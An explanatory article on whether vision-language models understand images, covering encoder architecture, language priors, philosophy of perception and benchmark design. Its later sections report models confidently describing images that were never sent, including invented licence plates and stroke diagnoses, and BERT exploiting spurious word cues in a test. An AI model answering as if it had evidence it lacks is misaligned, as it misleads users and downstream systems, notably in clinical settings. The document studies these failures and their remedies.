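# Whether vision-language models understand what they see, and how recognition is told apart from reasoning

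## How a vision-language model turns a picture into an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs, interpret charts and operate computers from screenshots. The strongest public models of late 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4) all accept images. Some researchers hold that the models understand the pictures, while others suspect that they name familiar things and infer the rest from language.

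A vision-language model can reach the same correct answer by reasoning about a picture or by recognizing a few objects in it, which makes the disagreement over whether it understands the picture hard to settle. In one example, a photograph shows several people beside a black SUV in an underground garage, with suitcases and backpacks around them. Asked what challenge these people face, a model correctly answers that they have to fit all their luggage into the car. It could have worked out from the picture how much luggage there is and how little room. It could also have registered only "people", "suitcases" and "car", and added what people with suitcases beside a car are usually doing.

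The exchange comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answer, which was correct and sensible, without receiving the photograph. It had five captions of the photograph and a list of coordinates for the people and bags, and one of the captions already described people trying to fit their luggage into an SUV.

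### From pixels to image tokens

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. A picture must be converted to the same form before the model can use it. To do this, most current vision-language models connect a vision encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on compressing image input.

The vision encoder is the network that turns an image into lists of numbers, one for each small patch. Its usual design goes back to Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who cut images into squares and treated the squares the way a language model treats words. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, gives

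N = HW / P²

patches. Take a phone photograph of 4032 by 3024 pixels and LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA. As *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes the procedure, the software pads the photograph to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels. The patches are 14 pixels wide, so there are 24 rows of 24, or 576 in all. For this photograph 144 of them contain nothing but padding. The shrinking is twelvefold, so each patch covers a square of 168 by 168 pixels in the original, and a line of print 20 pixels high arrives at the encoder less than two pixels high.

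Each patch starts as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value). The encoder multiplies them by a learned matrix and adds a learned marker for the patch's place in the sequence. The sequence then goes through many layers of attention, which update each patch's numbers using information from every other patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the place markers carry no information about two-dimensional layout when training begins. The network has to learn from data that, in a grid of 24 columns, patch 25 lies directly below patch 1.

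The encoder gives each patch a list of numbers that describes it in the context of the whole picture. The projector converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for words, and the converted lists are the image tokens. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, so the image tokens were H = WZ, where Z is the encoder's output. Liu and colleagues took Z from the encoder's second-to-last layer, and the model scored about one percentage point higher on a science benchmark than it did with the last layer. They guessed that the last layer captures the image as a whole but loses some local detail.

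More pixels do not always mean more image tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them in blocks of sixteen, which leaves 256 tokens. The language model can use a detail smaller than a block only if the averaging preserves it.

The language model then receives the image tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence. The image usually takes up most of it: *AdaptVision* (2025) puts the ratio of image tokens to text tokens as high as 20 to 1. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it and repeats the calculation with the longer sequence. If V stands for the image tokens, Q for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

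p(y₁ … y_L | V, Q) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, Q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁).

Every token of the answer therefore depends on the picture, the question and the words the model has already produced. Training determines how much weight each of these gets.

### How the parts learn

The vision encoder and the language model are usually trained separately, on different data. The encoder usually comes from contrastive training, in which it learns to match images with their captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI researchers trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each text. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion possible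 pairings, of which 32,768 are real. The step then adjusts both networks so that the lists become more alike for real pairs and less alike for false ones. In effect, the networks learn to pick the right caption for each image from 32,768 options, and the right image for each caption.

Radford and colleagues had first trained the system to predict the exact words of each caption. That version learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words occurred, not their order. Replacing the baseline's prediction task with matching images to captions made learning another four times more efficient. The finished CLIP classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 was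 trained on.

The training task also shapes what the encoder keeps. Contrastive training rewards features that help distinguish an image's caption from the other 32,767 in the batch. For a photograph captioned "two dogs on a beach", recognizing the dogs and the beach is nearly enough. Captions seldom mention details such as which dog partly hides the other, so training probably does little to preserve them.

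The language model has learned to predict text from a very large amount of it. Liu and colleagues joined the two parts in two stages. In the first, they kept the vision encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, until the language model could use its output. In the second, they trained the language model as well, on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with answers, and still kept the encoder fixed. They calculated the training error only on the answer tokens. Text-only models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, had written all 158,000 examples from captions and coordinates, as in the garage exchange.

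### Two sources for every answer

Before it meets its first image, the language model has already learned a lot about the world, such as that bananas are yellow and that people pack cars before a trip. Removing V from the formula above leaves the probability of an answer given the question alone, which is still well defined. This is the language prior, the answer a model would favour from the wording of the question and general knowledge, whatever the image shows. A model asked the colour of a banana in a photograph can say "yellow" because the image tokens carry that information or because the prior favours it. When the banana is yellow, we can't tell from the answer which of the two produced it.

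Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA a photograph of a full fridge containing yogurt and a box of strawberries, and asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA wrongly answered yes. The researchers suggested that the model at times treats an image as a "bag of patches", detecting both the yogurt and the strawberries but losing the relation between them. That may be right, but strawberry is also a very common flavour of yogurt, and a prior that leans towards "yes" would have given the same answer with no strawberries in the fridge. One photograph is not enough to separate the two explanations. A first test would be to remove the strawberries from the picture and ask again.

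But the prior is also useful. When the same researchers showed LLaVA a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle and asked what was unusual, it replied that people normally iron indoors, on an ironing board. The photograph does not contain that fact. A model without background knowledge could list the objects but could not say what was odd about them. The prior becomes a problem when it determines an answer that the picture should determine.

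### Training on images and text from the start

Some developers now mix images into training much earlier. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls the older method late fusion, because images are added after the language model has trained on text, and the newer one early fusion. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) described its models as "multimodal from the beginning". Among recent systems, *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose vision encoder learned from scratch by predicting the next token, with no contrastive stage. The model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) has no vision encoder, and a single projection layer passes the image patches directly to the language model.

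*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) argues that late fusion, which adds images after a model has trained on text, forces visual information to fit a space that language has already shaped. It reports that training on both from early on prevents what it calls "vision laziness". *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the report on an earlier Moonshot model, offers some support. With the total amounts of text and image data held constant, a model that received images throughout training scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, against 39.0 for a model that received them only in the last fifth. Liew and colleagues, who worked with much smaller models, found that late fusion led to better caption prediction, but that the advantage shrank as models grew and did not extend to vision benchmarks. They also estimated that, for learning to caption images, one token of plain text is worth only about 0.013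 of a caption token.

Early fusion still leaves the language prior in place. *More Than Seeing* (2026) explains that such training usually counts errors only on text tokens, so an image lowers the error only where it improves the prediction of the next word beyond what the preceding words allow. Models said to learn from images and text "from the start" may also build on earlier training. Kimi K2.5 was built from a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and its vision encoder began as a copy of one trained to match images with captions. When the Kimi Team then fine-tuned the model on text alone (trained it further on a smaller, selected set of examples), they found that "visual inputs are sometimes ignored". They responded by rewarding the model for correct results on tasks that cannot be solved without the image.

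### What a benchmark score measures

Most claims about how well these models handle images rest on visual question-answering benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, questions about them and agreed answers. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the agreed one. It must be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when every question has four options and 50% for yes-or-no questions.

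When answers are free-form, a person or model has to judge them, and the resulting score may not measure accuracy. LLaVA scored 85.1% on its developers' own test of 90 questions. A text-only GPT-4, which couldn't see the images, rated LLaVA's answers alongside answers that GPT-4 had written from descriptions of the images. The 85.1% is LLaVA's ratings relative to GPT-4's, not the share of questions it answered correctly.

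A model can score well above chance on questions that come with images without seeing the images, so accuracy alone does not show how much a model relies on vision. ScienceQA contains about 21,000 multiple-choice school science questions, some with an image and some without. On the questions with an image, Liu and colleagues report 88.00% for LLaVA and 87.50% for humans. Text-only GPT-4 scored 70.75% on the same questions without the images, while random guessing would average only 50% even if every question had just two options. The researchers' explanation is that some of these questions can be answered without the image.

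The remaining 17 points don't measure the picture's contribution, because the two models differed in other ways. LLaVA had trained on ScienceQA's training questions and GPT-4 had not, which favours LLaVA. On the other hand, GPT-4 was the stronger language model, and it lost many questions only because it replied that the image was missing instead of guessing. A cleaner comparison gives the same model the same questions with and without the image. Some researchers also examine the model's internal activity to see what information from the picture it contains.

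## What seeing, recognising, reasoning and understanding each require

Comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image shows whether the image made a difference, but not what the model did with it. The model may have registered some shapes, named the objects, worked out how they relate or grasped what is going on in the scene. People who argue over whether models "understand" pictures often have different abilities from this list in mind. Philosophers and neurologists distinguished these abilities long before vision-language models existed, mostly by finding cases in which one occurs without another.

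### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

Much of the later work on this starts from a distinction by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who in *What We See* separates the objects people see (a flower) from the properties they see (its colour) and the facts they see (that it is a daffodil). Suppose two people look at a daffodil from the same angle in the same light, and only one of them is a gardener. Both see the flower, but only the gardener sees that it is a daffodil. Dretske holds that their visual experience is exactly the same. A doctor reading an X-ray need not see more shadows than the patient, and sees more facts only because they know what the shadows indicate. PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, gives the simpler example of an infant who sees a piano but does not see it as a piano.

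A person can also see a fact without seeing the object it concerns. Dretske, for example, sees that a phone battery needs charging by looking at an icon on the screen, without seeing the battery.

According to a passage from Dretske's 1969 book *Seeing and Knowing*, quoted in the forum post *Dretske on seeing*, seeing an object requires visually telling it apart from its immediate surroundings, but not forming any belief about what it is. The object must also look some way to the viewer, and Dretske reserves the word "see" for things the viewer is conscious of. On that usage, nobody can say whether a model sees a circle without first settling whether the model is conscious.

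In *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2005) uses "sensation" for the early processing of light, "perception" for the steps that turn it into something thought can work with, and "experience" for the conscious part. Researchers who ask whether a model sees that two lines cross are asking about perception in Müller's sense, that is, whether information about the crossing gets from the pixels into a form the model can use to answer.

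Dretske also warns against concluding that people didn't see something because they don't know about it. Someone who glances at a row of thirteen grey balls and then at a row of twelve may well not notice that the rows differ. Yet they would have spotted a black ball among the thirteen immediately, so Dretske infers that they saw all thirteen. Similarly, a model's wrong answer doesn't prove that the relevant detail never reached it, because the error can arise later. Demircioğlu (2017), in *Dretske on non-epistemic seeing*, separates two claims that are easily confused here and argues against the version that Dretske defends. The first is that a person can see a thing without having a concept of it, as the infant does with the piano. The second, which someone could reject while accepting the first, is that a person can see a thing without noticing it, as the balls are meant to show.

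### The same drawing as a duck and as a rabbit

Recognition means assigning what is in the image to a known category, such as "daffodil" or "piano", and it can be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* distinguishes "seeing that", which implies being right, from "seeing as", which does not. A person can see that it is raining only if it is raining, but can see a straight stick as bent when half of it is under water. Seeing-as does not require belief either. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to people who know they are equal.

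Ludwig Wittgenstein's best-known example of seeing-as is a line drawing, adapted from one by the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, that can be seen as a duck's head or a rabbit's. Wittgenstein begins with the more ordinary case of a person who looks at a face and suddenly notices its likeness to another. The passage, quoted in Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein’s duck-rabbit.2* (2021), continues: "I see that it has not changed; and yet I see it differently". The duck-rabbit shows this more clearly because its two aspects "interfere with" one another, as Dinishak puts it, and nobody sees the duck and the rabbit at the same time.

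When a viewer of the duck-rabbit drawing stops seeing a rabbit and sees a duck, the lines on the page stay the same. Wittgenstein, quoted in *The aspect-blind* (mfok, 2012), says the viewer perceives no new property of the drawing but "an internal relation between it and other objects". Seeing the duck means relating the lines to ducks. Wittgenstein then wonders whether there could be an "aspect-blind" person, who sees the lines perfectly well but never experiences this change.

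Some philosophers conclude that concepts shape all experience, since the duck-rabbit drawing looks different when the viewer applies a different concept to it. Dretske's daffodil example suggests otherwise, because the gardener and the novice are supposed to have the same experience and differ only in what they know. I doubt that either example settles the matter for every case of recognition. It may not need settling for vision-language models, since both sides agree that registering the lines is different from putting them in a category. The duck-rabbit would be a poor test of a model, because it is so famous that a model could learn its name from captions without being able to interpret an unfamiliar drawing in two ways.

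### Seeing without recognising, and answering without seeing

Neurologists have met patients who come close to Wittgenstein's imagined aspect-blind person. Visual agnosia is a failure to recognise things by sight in people whose eyes work and who still know what such things are. In 1971 Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described a man who copied line drawings accurately but could not say what he had drawn. After copying a pig, he thought it might be a dog or some other animal. He must have seen the lines in detail to copy them.

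The psychologists Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied H.J.A., a man who lost the ability to recognise most objects after a stroke. When shown a drawing of a carrot, he said that the bottom point seemed solid and the other bits feathery, and wondered whether it was some sort of brush. Yet he could describe a carrot at length when he heard the word. He could see the drawing's parts and knew what a carrot was, but he couldn't recognise the carrot from its parts, so he tried to reason out what it was.

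H.J.A. guessed wrong, but if he had guessed "carrot", his answer would have looked the same as anyone else's, and a benchmark that counts correct answers would have marked it correct. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar problem in LLaVA, writing that it at times treats an image as a "bag of patches". A model's account of how it reached its answer is harder to trust than a patient's, which can be checked against how long he took and which features he mentioned.

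People with blindsight can respond to things they say they cannot see. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported on D.B., who was blind in part of his visual field after surgeons removed some of his visual cortex. When a light appeared in the blind region, D.B. said he saw nothing. When pressed to guess, he pointed to it fairly accurately, and he could usually tell a horizontal line from a vertical one.

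Philosophers disagree about what to call blindsight. Dretske declines to call it seeing, because the patient is not conscious of the light, and describes it as information that steers a guess. David Armstrong, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, counted it as genuine perception. He compared a person who knows something by perception to a thermometer, because he thought such knowledge depends on a lawlike connection between the state of the world and the state of the perceiver, with or without a conscious feel. The philosopher Ian Phillips has disputed the facts, arguing that blindsight patients have faint, degraded experiences which they are reluctant to report as seeing. If that is right, blindsight is a poor example of vision without experience, but the patients' reports would then be an unreliable guide to what they experience, which would also make experience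 hard to study from the outside.

### Saying "red" without knowing what follows

Recognition can occur without understanding, and the standard example is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is in view. The example comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who uses it to explain the work of an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom reads Sellars as saying that observation combines two abilities. The first is a reliable tendency to respond differently to different things. The parrot has this ability, and so does a thermostat. Brandom even attributes it to a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

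The second ability is to use the response in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. A person who says "That's red" takes it to imply that the thing is coloured, to follow from its being scarlet, and to rule out its being green. The parrot makes none of these connections. Sellars distinguished moves that enter language from perception (a red thing appears, the speaker says "red") from moves within language (the thing is red, so it is coloured). On this account, entry moves alone do not amount to understanding, and moves within language have no content unless something enters from perception.

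Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, gives another example. Suppose someone hands you a wand whose handle lights up whenever you point it at something "grivey". You go around the house and find that cats and doorknobs are grivey, while dogs and window shades are not. You can now apply the label without ever making a mistake, but you have no idea what you have found out, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until you learn that the owner put red ones on boxes to throw away. Then you know what to do with a box that has a red one. Brandom sums this up by calling description "classification with consequences".

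A speaker also knows when not to trust a label. In a story by Sellars, John works in a tie shop and names colours reliably until someone installs electric lights. Under them, he calls some ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green" instead, which expresses the same inclination to call the tie green without claiming that it is. The parrot would not make this adjustment. A vision-language model has the same problem with a photograph that has a strong colour cast, and to solve it the model needs to know something about light as well as colour words.

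The most serious objection to this account is that it seems to deny concepts to animals and babies. Fodor and Lepore, in *Brandom's Burdens*, note that most philosophers who explain concepts through abilities give some weight to applying them correctly, while Brandom gives this almost none. Infants can spot dogs before they can talk, but if a concept requires mastery of words and reasons, spotting dogs is no sign of having the concept of a dog. It also becomes unclear how a child acquires a first concept. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a general challenge to explain how rational thought grows, step by step, out of abilities that people share with infants and other animals. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, argues that the challenge can be met only by dropping the language requirement, and proposes treating concepts as representations that a creature can recombine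 freely to solve problems.

Brandom's reply won't satisfy everybody. He lets people call pure labelling a kind of concept, "so as not to be beastly to the beasts", as long as they don't credit the labeller with what belongs to description. This makes the disagreement partly about the word "concept" and leaves Dreyfus's question unanswered. Gauker (2026) raises a different objection, that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions are or how anyone should evaluate them.

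Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, accepts Brandom's requirement for the sake of argument but denies that parrots fail it. Alex was an African grey whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for thirty years. Pepperberg reported that he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six. Nelson thinks the colour labels would not persuade Brandom, since sorting by colour could still be labelling. (Researchers in the 1970s had trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed trees, and critics replied that a person can learn to sort engine distributors from other car parts by shape without knowing what a distributor is.) Counting is different because "How many?" always means "how many of what?", so a bird that answers correctly has to connect a number with the category it is counting. Nelson takes that to be an inferential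 connection between concepts. Alex might have picked up unintended cues from the experimenters, as the horse Clever Hans did, but Nelson answers that Pepperberg controlled for this in many ways.

Vision-language models fit neither side of the example. Asked what follows from a thing's being red, a model will typically output that the thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and probably something about wavelengths. It learned most of these inferences from text, before it was trained on images. Like the parrot, it also has the entry move, in its case a trained response to certain pixels. So the model has both of Sellars's abilities, at least in outward form, but it is unclear whether they are joined, that is, whether its inferences start from what it registered in this picture or only from the words of the question. The case of H.J.A. shows that a person can have good sight and plenty of knowledge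 but a faulty connection between them.

### Where recognition stops and reasoning starts

Reasoning means using rules, relations or background knowledge to draw a conclusion that goes beyond what was recognised. In the garage photograph, a viewer who has recognised the suitcases and the car still has to reason to conclude that the suitcases may not fit. Reasoning doesn't need sight, because someone who had only read a list of the luggage and the size of the car's boot could draw the same conclusion.

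The line between seeing and reasoning moves with practice. A beginner at chess works out that the king is in check by following the lines of attack one after another, while a good player just sees it. Similarly, a radiologist may see a fracture that a student has to infer. Müller uses the chess example against the idea that the visual system delivers a fixed stock of basic categories such as "dog", and quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who found no "presently surveyable limit" to what can count as an observation. Sellars also held that people can come to apply theoretical concepts directly to what they see, where they once had to infer.

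Whether a question calls for reasoning depends partly on who is answering it. A benchmark may label a question about a circuit diagram "visual reasoning", and most people would have to reason to answer it. A model trained on a great many circuit diagrams might answer it by recognition instead. It might also have learned what the answer to such questions usually is, which is neither recognition nor reasoning. The benchmark's label can't distinguish these cases, so a careful experiment has to vary how familiar the material is separately from how much has to be worked out.

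### Four standards for understanding a picture

Seeing, recognising and reasoning can each be defined precisely enough to test. "Understanding" is harder to define, and some researchers would rather not apply the word to machines at all. The survey paper *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics say such talk promotes pseudoscience and exaggerates what the systems can do, and that an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended editing it out of papers. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a poll that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

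Such an even split suggests that the two sides mean different things by "understanding". Mitchell and Krakauer wrote about language models, but the positions they describe also apply to pictures and amount to four alternative standards for understanding one: performing reliably on new cases, making inferences that hold up when the picture changes, having the right internal organisation, or having conscious experience of what is seen.

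We mostly judge one another's understanding by reliable performance, as in classrooms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas applied this standard to LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, and concluded from its conversation that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". *Understanding Understanding* (2024) tries to make the approach more systematic with a framework that assesses understanding through questions, answers and explanations, and lets the assessor choose which ones the subject requires.

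The usual objection is that a system can be reliable for the wrong reason. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is a test in which the reader gets a short argument and has to pick which of two statements fits it. One argument holds that felons should be allowed to vote, and that stealing a car at 17 should not bar a person from full citizenship for life. The statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a language model from 2018, did nearly as well as people. A research group then found that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group rebuilt the test to remove such clues, BERT's performance dropped to essentially random guessing. To my mind this counts against the test more than against the standard, since BERT failed when given proper new cases. But it is hard to know whether a test's cases are proper. Mitchell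 and Krakauer suspect that any test might contain patterns that no human would notice but a large enough model would exploit. They also ask whether such patterns should still be called spurious if they work everywhere.

The second standard requires more than a high score. A model should drop its answer about fitting the luggage if someone edits the suitcases out of the garage photograph, but keep it if someone only repaints the car. This is close to Brandom's view that grasping a concept is a practical ability to tell what follows from it and what it rules out. Mitchell and Krakauer likewise hold that human concepts make it possible to reason about what would happen if things were different. An experimenter can check directly whether a model meets this standard by changing one thing at a time.

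Fodor and Lepore object that Brandom never says which inferences a person must be able to draw to grasp a concept. A metallurgist can draw far more conclusions about tellurium than the rest of us. Brandom takes that to show a better grasp of the concept, while Fodor and Lepore say that the metallurgist just knows more about tellurium. They add that if grasping a concept required every inference the facts support, only God would have any concepts. Pictures raise the same problem, because there is no agreed number of changes that a model must handle before it counts as understanding the garage. Brandom also requires the speaker to be committed to the claim and answerable for it, which we cannot check with edited photographs. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree by this standard, which seems reasonable to me.

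In Mitchell and Krakauer's own account, humanlike understanding depends on a system's internal workings. They say people understand through concepts, which they describe as internal models of things, situations and the self, linked by knowledge of causes. These models are compact, which they compare to the way astronomy became simpler as Ptolemy's many epicycles gave way to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's few laws. By this standard, a system that gave all the right answers from an enormous table of correlations would not understand. In 2022 they judged that the language models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, showed only limited signs of the abilities that internal models give people. Those systems have long been superseded, but the standard does not depend on that judgement.

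There are two objections to the view that understanding requires human-like concepts. First, researchers disagree about what human concepts are, including how far they are innate, whether they rest on bodily experience, and how much they depend on language, so it is not clear what to look for inside a model. Second, it may be parochial to insist that understanding work as it does in humans. Mitchell and Krakauer take this possibility seriously, and mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible example of a new kind of understanding that relies on statistics at a scale no person could manage.

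The remaining standard for understanding is conscious experience. Its defenders point out that a language model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having been tickled. In Mitchell and Krakauer's summary of the argument, understanding a tickle means connecting the word with a sensation rather than with another word. One could say the same of red. Many people find this obvious, which probably explains why some would deny that a model understands a sunset, however well it answered questions about one. John Searle's Chinese Room is a related argument about whether handling symbols by rule could ever give them meaning.

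Armstrong's thermometer and the blindsight patients, who seem to pick up facts by eye without any experience, count against this view. Sellars also gave sentience no role in explaining knowledge. On Brandom's reading, a parrot that feels something and a machine that feels nothing both fall short of knowledge because neither can give reasons. In Dretske's daffodil example, experience isn't enough for knowledge either, since the novice has the same experience as the gardener but lacks the knowledge. The evidence from blindsight is limited, though. D.B. answered simple questions when pressed to guess, but he did not look around the blind part of his field and describe a scene. Understanding a whole picture may still require experience in people, even though telling a horizontal line from a vertical one does not.

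Experiments can test the first two standards by showing a model new and altered pictures and scoring its answers, and they can test part of the third. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's internal activity to find out whether a piece of information can be read from it. They can also copy some of that activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes, a method called activation patching. These methods show what information is present and whether the model uses it, but they can't show that the information is organised correctly unless someone first specifies the correct organisation.

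No experiment described so far, on models or on people, tests for experience without relying on what the subject reports. D.B.'s case is interesting only because he said that he saw nothing. A vision-language model has learned to write from people who can see, so it would describe how a picture looks whether or not the picture looked any way to the model. Even a complete and accurate list of everything in the garage would not show that the model had experiences. Dretske argues in another paper, *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, that what sets us apart from a creature with no inner life is our awareness of things, not the things we are aware of, so either could produce the same list.

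## How much models can answer without the image

Researchers tested question-answering systems without the image long before today's models existed. In 2016 the most widely used set of questions about photographs was VQA (visual question answering). "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of its questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a system answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, and people rarely ask about a clock tower when the picture doesn't have one.

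A small network that received only the question scored 48.2% on this collection, while the winner of that year's competition, which also received the photograph, scored 60.4%. Goyal and colleagues tried to make guessing ineffective by giving each question a second photograph. They showed workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A system that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to both, so it must get at least one wrong. For 22% of the questions the workers found no such picture, sometimes because exceptions are hard to find, such as a photograph of a banana that isn't yellow.

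Systems trained on the old collection did worse on the balanced one. The competition winner fell to 54.2% and the question-only network to 41.4%. After training on the balanced data, they reached 59.1% and 43.0%. The winner, which also used the photographs, then led the question-only network by 16 points, up from 12 on the old collection, a modest improvement.

Guessing still helped after balancing, because the most common answers in the training questions were also the most common in the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by reshuffling the questions. In its version, tennis is the most common sport in training and skiing the most common in the test, while the photographs are of the same kind in both. A system that recognises skiing when it appears should hardly be affected. The 2016 winner's accuracy fell from 61.0% to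 34.4%. On yes-or-no questions it fell from 81.6% to 38.0%, which is worse than chance, because the system still favoured the answers that had been common in training.

Those systems learned their language prior from a few hundred thousand questions in one collection. Current models learn theirs from trillions of words of text, so rebalancing a single benchmark removes very little of it.

### Answers about pictures nobody sent

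In March 2026 a group at Stanford tested how current models respond to questions about an image that isn't there. Their test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. The researchers sent each question without an image and gave no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages, meaning confident descriptions of an image that was never supplied. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had mirage rates above 60%.

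With no image supplied, Gemini 3 Pro read out the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described the textbook features of the tissue it named. Gemini 3 Pro also reported a large stroke on a missing brain scan. When the researchers asked for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images, the answers leaned towards serious disease. Such answers could do harm if an upload fails inside a hospital's software, because the next program in the chain might receive a diagnosis instead of an error message.

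How often models answer as if they had an image depends a good deal on the wording around the question. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves scores on ordinary tests. In the Stanford experiment, the same instruction raised mirage rates for nearly every model. The companies' chat apps point out a missing image more often than the same models do when a program calls them directly, but a line saying that one image was attached largely removed the difference. Part of the behaviour is therefore a response to a false premise, since a user who writes "this chest X-ray" implies that there is one, though a person would still reply that the attachment is missing.

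Other groups have since found similar rates when the model receives the wrong image instead of none. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples in ten subject areas, pairing questions with related, unrelated or blank images. When the evidence was missing, the models answered as if they had it in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports 45.0% to 88.2% for ten more models.

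Both papers propose a remedy. Miah and colleagues use a separate copy of CLIP, the image-caption matcher, to check whether the picture fits the question, and withhold the answer if it doesn't. This check alone cut the mirage rate to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* instead traces mirages to the training objective, and changes the training so that the model learns to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. Rates fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The models stopped describing blank images, and the remaining errors involved wrong images from the right field, such as a scan that belongs to another question. However, the models also began to refuse some questions whose image was suitable. Current methods can therefore teach a model to detect missing evidence. It is harder to establish whether a model uses the evidence it has, because, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes,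 nobody can tell from an answer alone that a model disregarded the image. That paper looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity.

### The mirage score

To put a number on how much of a benchmark a model can do blind, the Stanford group defined the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images.

MMMU-Pro is a set of 1,730 university-level exam questions with diagrams, charts and photographs. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them (47.9%) correctly without the images and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, is 47.9 / 76.0, or 63%. The average mirage score across four models and six benchmarks was between 70% and 80%.

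Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* to prevent models from answering questions without the image. They took an older exam collection, ran four text-only models on it ten times each, and removed every question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times in ten. They also raised the number of options from four to ten. The filter could only catch questions that text-only models of 2024 could answer, and GPT-5.1 is a far stronger language model than any of those.

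The scores below are calculated from raw counts that the Stanford group published for three models on three benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical exam questions. MicroVQA contains questions that biologists wrote about microscope images.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 |
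| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 |

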